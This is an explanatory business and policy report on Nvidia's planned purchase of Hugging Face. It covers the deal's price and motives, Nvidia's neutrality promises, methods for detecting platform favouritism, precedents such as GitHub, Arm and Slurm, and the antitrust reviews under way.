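Nvidia is paying exactly $12,930,300,000, Huang wrote in the announcement. The figure looks like a joke, since 129303 is the hugging-face emoji's number in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's securities filing, puts the cash payment to stockholders at about $11.9 billion. Up to $1 billion more is in shares meant to persuade employees to stay, an average of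 up to $4 million for each of Hugging Face's roughly 250 employees. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

The price is about 129 times Hugging Face's annual revenue at June's rate ($12.93 billion ÷ $100 million), or 86 times the $150 million reported in August. Nvidia can easily afford it, since the price equals about ten days of sales at the $115.8 billion it reported for the quarter that ended in October. In *Nvidia*, Morningstar calls the deal immaterial to the company's financial results but expects it to improve Nvidia's position among open-source developers.

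SiliconANGLE points out that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm are among Hugging Face's investors, so some of the money will go to Nvidia's competitors. After the sale, they will have no say if Hugging Face neglects their chips.

### Why Hugging Face changed its mind

Hugging Face agreed to give Nvidia complete control less than a year after refusing a smaller investment from it. Late in 2025 Nvidia had offered to invest $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion, which would have bought it about 7% of the company. OODA Loop's *Why AI start-up Hugging Face turned down a $500mn Nvidia deal*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, says Hugging Face refused because it did not want a single dominant investor who could sway its decisions.

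Clément Delangue explained the change in a CNBC television interview, *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026). He said the company had realised over the summer that open-source AI was at a turning point and needed more resources, scale and visibility, so he went to see Huang. He also said the July intrusion had shown why defenders need open models. In his view, most people could either rent AI from a few closed companies or own and build it themselves. He wanted Hugging Face to grow from 18 million users to 100 million.

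These reasons explain why Hugging Face wanted to grow, but not why it had to give up its independence. The company was close to profitability and had spent only about half the money it had raised by late 2025. It could probably have found other investors, though perhaps not one able to supply computing power on Nvidia's scale. Otto, who heads Visible Alpha research at S&P Global, told Axios that Hugging Face "likely needs deeper pockets to scale". The price may also have mattered, since stockholders will receive about 70% more than the company was worth under Nvidia's earlier offer.

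Huang told CNBC that he first wished Hugging Face would stay independent, but that other companies were bidding and Nvidia had to offer $12.9 billion to win. He and Delangue would not name the other bidders. According to SiliconANGLE, Salesforce reportedly tried to buy Hugging Face before Nvidia did. Asked whether he had paid to keep other companies from owning Hugging Face, Huang said no, and that open models were a large source of growth for Nvidia.

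Huang also said that cloud providers account for only half of Nvidia's business and that open models largely drive the rest. That is hard to reconcile with Jed Ellerbroek's estimate that seven customers provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue, because those customers include OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Next Web suggests another motive. Nvidia reportedly scaled back its own cloud service about a year before the deal, and Hugging Face already has customers who rent processors. Nvidia has promised to help pay for tens of billions of dollars' worth of cloud computing for its largest customers. If those customers don't use all of it, Nvidia could sell the spare capacity to Hugging Face's users, which would give Nvidia a direct interest in where those users' requests go.

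### What Nvidia has promised

Huang made these promises in the announcement:

- The platform will stay open to "the entire AI ecosystem".
- Developers will choose their own models, software frameworks, clouds, inference providers and computing platforms.
- Nobody will need Nvidia's chips to build on Hugging Face or deploy a model through it.
- Hugging Face will keep supporting open-source and open-weight models "from every model builder".
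- It will keep supporting work on more than one cloud and more than one make of chip.

Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a web page that tracks whether companies keep their word, groups the promises differently and counts four. Three are in the securities filing: the platform stays open, users can keep uploading and downloading any models and datasets they choose, and other chipmakers' products stay supported. The fourth, that nobody will need Nvidia's chips, comes only from Huang. Delangue said on CNBC that the founders and staff would join Nvidia and run a neutral platform within it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) also reports that the platform would not put Nvidia's hardware ahead of competing chips.

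The written promises mostly rule out exclusion, so Nvidia could keep all of them and still make its own chips the easiest choice. Huang doesn't mention in his post how Nvidia may use information about Hugging Face's customers, how long the promises last or who will check them. A competitor such as AMD probably could not go to court to enforce a promise in a blog post.

### How favouritism might work, and how to detect it

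Outsiders cannot watch Hugging Face's staff make decisions, so they would have to compare how the platform treats different companies before and after the sale. Recording needs to start before the sale closes to show whether any favouritism predates it.

**Search ranking.** Many developers start looking for a model on the trending list, and Hugging Face could move Nvidia's models up it. Outsiders don't know the exact formula, but they can see each model's likes, downloads and position. A researcher could record these every day for several thousand models and work out which position a given number of new likes and downloads usually earns. Suppose models with 500 new likes in a week appear around 30th, whoever made them. If Nvidia's models later appear around 15th with the same number while everyone else's stay around 30th, Hugging Face is probably favouring them. It would be harder to judge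 a change that promoted models stored in a number format that only Nvidia's chips process quickly, because Hugging Face could defend it as a reward for speed.

A user who sends a question through Inference Providers can name a provider or let Hugging Face choose one. The Next Web lists Together AI, SambaNova and Groq among the providers, and SambaNova and Groq designed their own chips. To check whether Hugging Face favors providers that use Nvidia's chips, a tester could send 1,000 identical requests, record which provider answers each one, and time all the providers directly. If Hugging Face claims to pick the fastest provider, its choices should roughly match the timings. Suppose providers using Nvidia's chips are fastest 60% of the time but receive 70% of the requests. With 1,000 requests, chance would normally cause a difference of no more than about 3 percentage points (2 × √(0.6 × 0.4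 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031), so a 10-point difference would need another explanation. Using several accounts would help in case the company treats known testers differently.

Most users never change default settings. The Transformers library could choose the quickest method for Nvidia's chips automatically but leave AMD's customers to find theirs in the documentation. The code is public and Git records every change, so anyone can see when a default changed and who changed it. A tester can also measure the effect by running the same model on both makes of chip, first with the default settings and then with the best ones. If the best settings make the model 5% faster on an Nvidia chip but 40% faster on an AMD one, the defaults suit Nvidia better. Hugging Face's website has no such public history. If its menus for renting a machine began listing Nvidia's processors first, outsiders would need dated screenshots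 to prove that the order had changed.

Hugging Face's engineers decide which chips to support first when a new model comes out and which bug reports to answer first. A chip from one of Nvidia's rivals could be supported and still get a working version of the model weeks late. This would matter because active interest in an open model lasts only about six weeks on average. A researcher can easily measure the delay by counting the days from each major model's release until it runs properly on each make of chip, and can also compare how long the engineers take to fix bugs on each. Any difference would be harder to explain. AMD and Intel employ people who contribute to the same software, so a longer delay might mean that those companies had assigned fewer engineers to the work.

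If Nvidia used Hugging Face's data on what developers download, that would be the hardest kind of favouritism to detect. Hugging Face can see which accounts download which models, often long before a trend appears in public figures. It also stores private models for paying customers, including companies that compete with Nvidia. If a large bank began downloading dozens of models prepared for AMD's chips, that information would be useful to Nvidia's sales staff, and outsiders could not see whether they had looked at it. The best protection would be a rule that keeps such information from the rest of Nvidia, with a log of who has read it and an independent auditor to check the log. Without those, the public would probably learn of abuse only from a whistleblower or a lawsuit.

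The first four of the five can leave traces that outsiders can measure, though routing and ranking require continuous testing. Inside the Suits plans to check the promises when the sale closes and again a year later. It will check whether people can still upload, download and run a model made for AMD or Intel chips "on equal footing". The test is sensible, but annual checks would miss a brief preference for Nvidia during an important launch.

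### What would hold Nvidia back

Hugging Face's main software, including the Transformers library, is free for anyone to copy and change. If Nvidia neglected the library's support for other companies' chips, AMD, Google and Amazon could pay engineers to maintain their own version. Users can also change the address from which the library downloads models, so they could switch to another host and keep their programs.

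Copying the most popular models would be fairly cheap. About 44,000 repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. If they averaged 20 gigabytes, storing all 880 terabytes would cost between $7,040 and $15,840 a month at Hugging Face's list prices. Sending the files to millions of users would cost far more, but a large cloud company could afford it. Some licences and access restrictions would also make copying harder. ModelScope already hosts many of the same models.

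Persuading developers and users to move together would be much harder. A rival would also start without Hugging Face's discussions, model family trees and years of download figures. Most people would not move just because the trending list had become slightly biased.

Nvidia has its own reasons to run the platform fairly. Huang told CNBC that the company benefits whenever AI advances, and he dismissed restricting the platform to Nvidia's chips as contrary to the spirit of open development. If many developers left, Nvidia would lose much of what it had paid for. Open models also help Nvidia find customers beyond the few large companies designing their own chips.

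However, Nvidia has a motive for mild favouritism, because its chip business is so much larger than Hugging Face. At October's rate, Nvidia's sales are about $463 billion a year, while Hugging Face's revenue is $150 million. A change to the platform that increased Nvidia's sales by 0.1% would bring in about three times Hugging Face's entire revenue. Obvious discrimination would drive developers away and attract regulators, so small advantages are more likely.

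### Who controls llama.cpp and safetensors

In February 2026 Georgi Gerganov and his team, who maintain llama.cpp, joined Hugging Face. They kept control of the project's technical direction, and the software stayed free. The move gave the small team steady funding for a program that many people depend on. When Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face seven months later, it was also set to become the team's employer.

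Llama.cpp is important for neutrality because it runs models on almost any hardware, including Apple laptops, AMD and Intel graphics cards, and ordinary processors. Many people use it because they don't own an expensive Nvidia card. Nvidia would gain little from damaging it, since the program also makes Nvidia's consumer cards more useful. But Nvidia could ask the team to spend more time on features for its own chips. Llama.cpp includes a tool that measures how fast a model runs on a given machine. Volunteers could use it to test every new version on the same set of computers and see whether the gap between Nvidia's chips and the rest was growing.

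The code has a permissive licence, so others could continue the project without Nvidia. The people who understand the code best might not join them.

By contrast, Hugging Face no longer controls safetensors, the file format it created because older model files could carry malicious code. That spring it handed control to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and whose members include both Nvidia and AMD. Hugging Face's engineers still lead the daily work, so some of the format's maintainers will work for Nvidia. But the foundation owns the name, so Nvidia will not acquire it with the company.

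Such a transfer protects competitors better than a promise, because the owner cannot simply reverse it. Hugging Face could do the same with Transformers before the sale closes, and Gerganov's team could do it with llama.cpp. This would protect the software but not the Hub. A foundation would struggle to pay for the Hub's storage, and Nvidia is unlikely to spend $12.9 billion on a site it could not control.

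### GitHub, Arm and Slurm

AiSeek's *DOJ probes Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) gives Microsoft's purchase of GitHub as the closest business comparison. Microsoft agreed to pay $7.5 billion for GitHub in 2018 and promised to keep it open and independently run. Many programmers distrusted Microsoft, which had spent years fighting open-source software, and some moved their projects to a rival, GitLab. The European Commission approved the purchase, reasoning that developers were able and willing to leave, so Microsoft would have no incentive to close GitHub off.

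The Commission was largely right. GitHub had about 28 million users at the time of the sale and more than 180 million by late 2025. People can still use it to write software for any cloud or operating system. Microsoft benefited in a way that few of its critics had discussed in 2018. In 2021 GitHub launched Copilot, a paid assistant that suggests code. It used a model from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested, and OpenAI had trained that model partly on public code from GitHub. Some programmers objected that their code had been used without their permission. Copilot's users could not choose models from Anthropic and Google until 2024. In 2025 GitHub's chief executive announced his departure, and Microsoft moved GitHub into its AI division, ending about seven years of independence.

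This suggests that Nvidia may well keep the Hub open to everyone while using it to launch services that others cannot easily match. A yearly check on uploads and downloads would not detect that. The comparison is limited, though, because Microsoft was much less dominant in programming tools than Nvidia is in AI chips.

Buying Arm would have been more dangerous for Nvidia's competitors than buying Hugging Face. Arm, a British company, designs the basic architecture of the processors in almost every mobile phone and licenses it to other chipmakers. Nvidia agreed to buy it for $40 billion in 2020 and promised to keep licensing it to everyone on neutral terms. Regulators in America, Britain and the EU were not convinced. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia gave up two months later.

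The commission had worried that Nvidia could refuse rivals Arm's technology or give them worse terms. That concern is weaker with Hugging Face, because competitors can copy Transformers but had no right to copy Arm's designs. The commission had also worried that customers might stop telling Arm about their unreleased products if a rival owned it. Hugging Face is in a similar position when it stores an unreleased model for a company that competes with Nvidia.

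The most recent precedent is Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD in December 2025. SchedMD develops Slurm, a free program that decides whose work runs next on a shared supercomputer. More than half of the hundred fastest supercomputers use it. Nvidia promised to keep Slurm open source and neutral between chipmakers. One year is too short to judge that promise, because if Nvidia put less effort into supporting other companies' chips, the effects would build up slowly, and supercomputer centres do not update their software often.

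| Purchase | What the buyer promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, by Microsoft (2018) | To keep it open and independent | It stayed open, but Microsoft absorbed it after about seven years |
| Arm, by Nvidia (2020) | To license its designs on neutral terms | Nvidia gave up after regulators objected |
| SchedMD, maker of Slurm, by Nvidia (2025) | To keep Slurm open source and neutral | Too early to tell |
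| Hugging Face, by Nvidia (2026) | To keep it open to all models, clouds and chips | Not yet complete |

### The competition reviews

The US Justice Department is asking how the purchase would affect competition. Reuters reported on 28 October, citing two anonymous sources, that officials are looking into whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to harm rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*). Nvidia and the department declined to comment.

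American law forbids purchases that may substantially reduce competition. Hugging Face sells no chips, so the purchase would not remove a competitor from Nvidia's main market. Officials therefore have to consider whether Nvidia could use the platform against rival chipmakers and whether it would profit from doing so. The five means of influence are relevant to whether it could, and the difference in size between the two businesses is relevant to whether it would profit. Nvidia will no doubt argue that developers can leave the platform whenever they like.

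The department can sue to stop the purchase, let it go ahead, or approve it on conditions. Conditions could make Nvidia's promises enforceable in court. In 2011, the department let Google buy ITA Software, whose flight data many travel sites used. It required Google to continue licensing the software to competitors and to keep their confidential information away from the rest of the company. Similar terms could cover the use of customers' data, which Huang's post did not mention.

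According to Stan, a separate Justice Department inquiry into Nvidia that began under President Biden covers its acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether it has pressured buyers of its chips. Officials are reportedly also examining whether Nvidia arranged a $20 billion deal with Groq in a way that avoided a merger review. In that deal, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company. Groq is one of the providers Hugging Face can send requests to, so Nvidia now has ties to a company that seemed to offer users an alternative to its chips.

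Stan also mentions an antitrust investigation of Nvidia in France, but it began before the purchase and concerns Nvidia's wider conduct. The EU may have no automatic right to review the sale. Even under the lower of its two sets of thresholds, at least two of the merging companies must each have annual EU sales of more than €100 million. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue in 2025 was about $67 million. A member state can sometimes ask the European Commission to review a smaller deal, as Italy did in 2024 when Nvidia was buying the Israeli software company Run:ai. The Commission approved that purchase without conditions.

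Stan reports that Nvidia is also in talks to take over Reflection AI, an American start-up that makes open models, or to increase its existing investment in the company. SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinational companies, notes that Nvidia has invested across the entire industry, including in some of its actual or potential competitors. Each new stake in a model developer gives Nvidia another reason to care whose models the Hub displays first.

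### Huang's resignation and return

Huang left Nvidia on 12 November. According to NPR, he resigned after reports about his personal conduct that were unrelated to Hugging Face. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily. Huang had negotiated the purchase, led the summer's open letter and promised that nobody would need Nvidia's chips, so his departure raised doubts about whether his successor would keep the company's promises.

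Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported the next day that Delangue had reaffirmed his commitment to open-source AI while Nvidia's strategy was uncertain. But he could not commit Nvidia to it. Once the sale closes, he will be an Nvidia employee, and a new chief executive there could overrule or replace him.

Nvidia's board soon ended the uncertainty by reinstating Huang on 23 November, and he resumed work on 1 December. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Nvidia still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and that Delangue said the leadership changes had not derailed it. The companies were still waiting for regulators to approve the sale.
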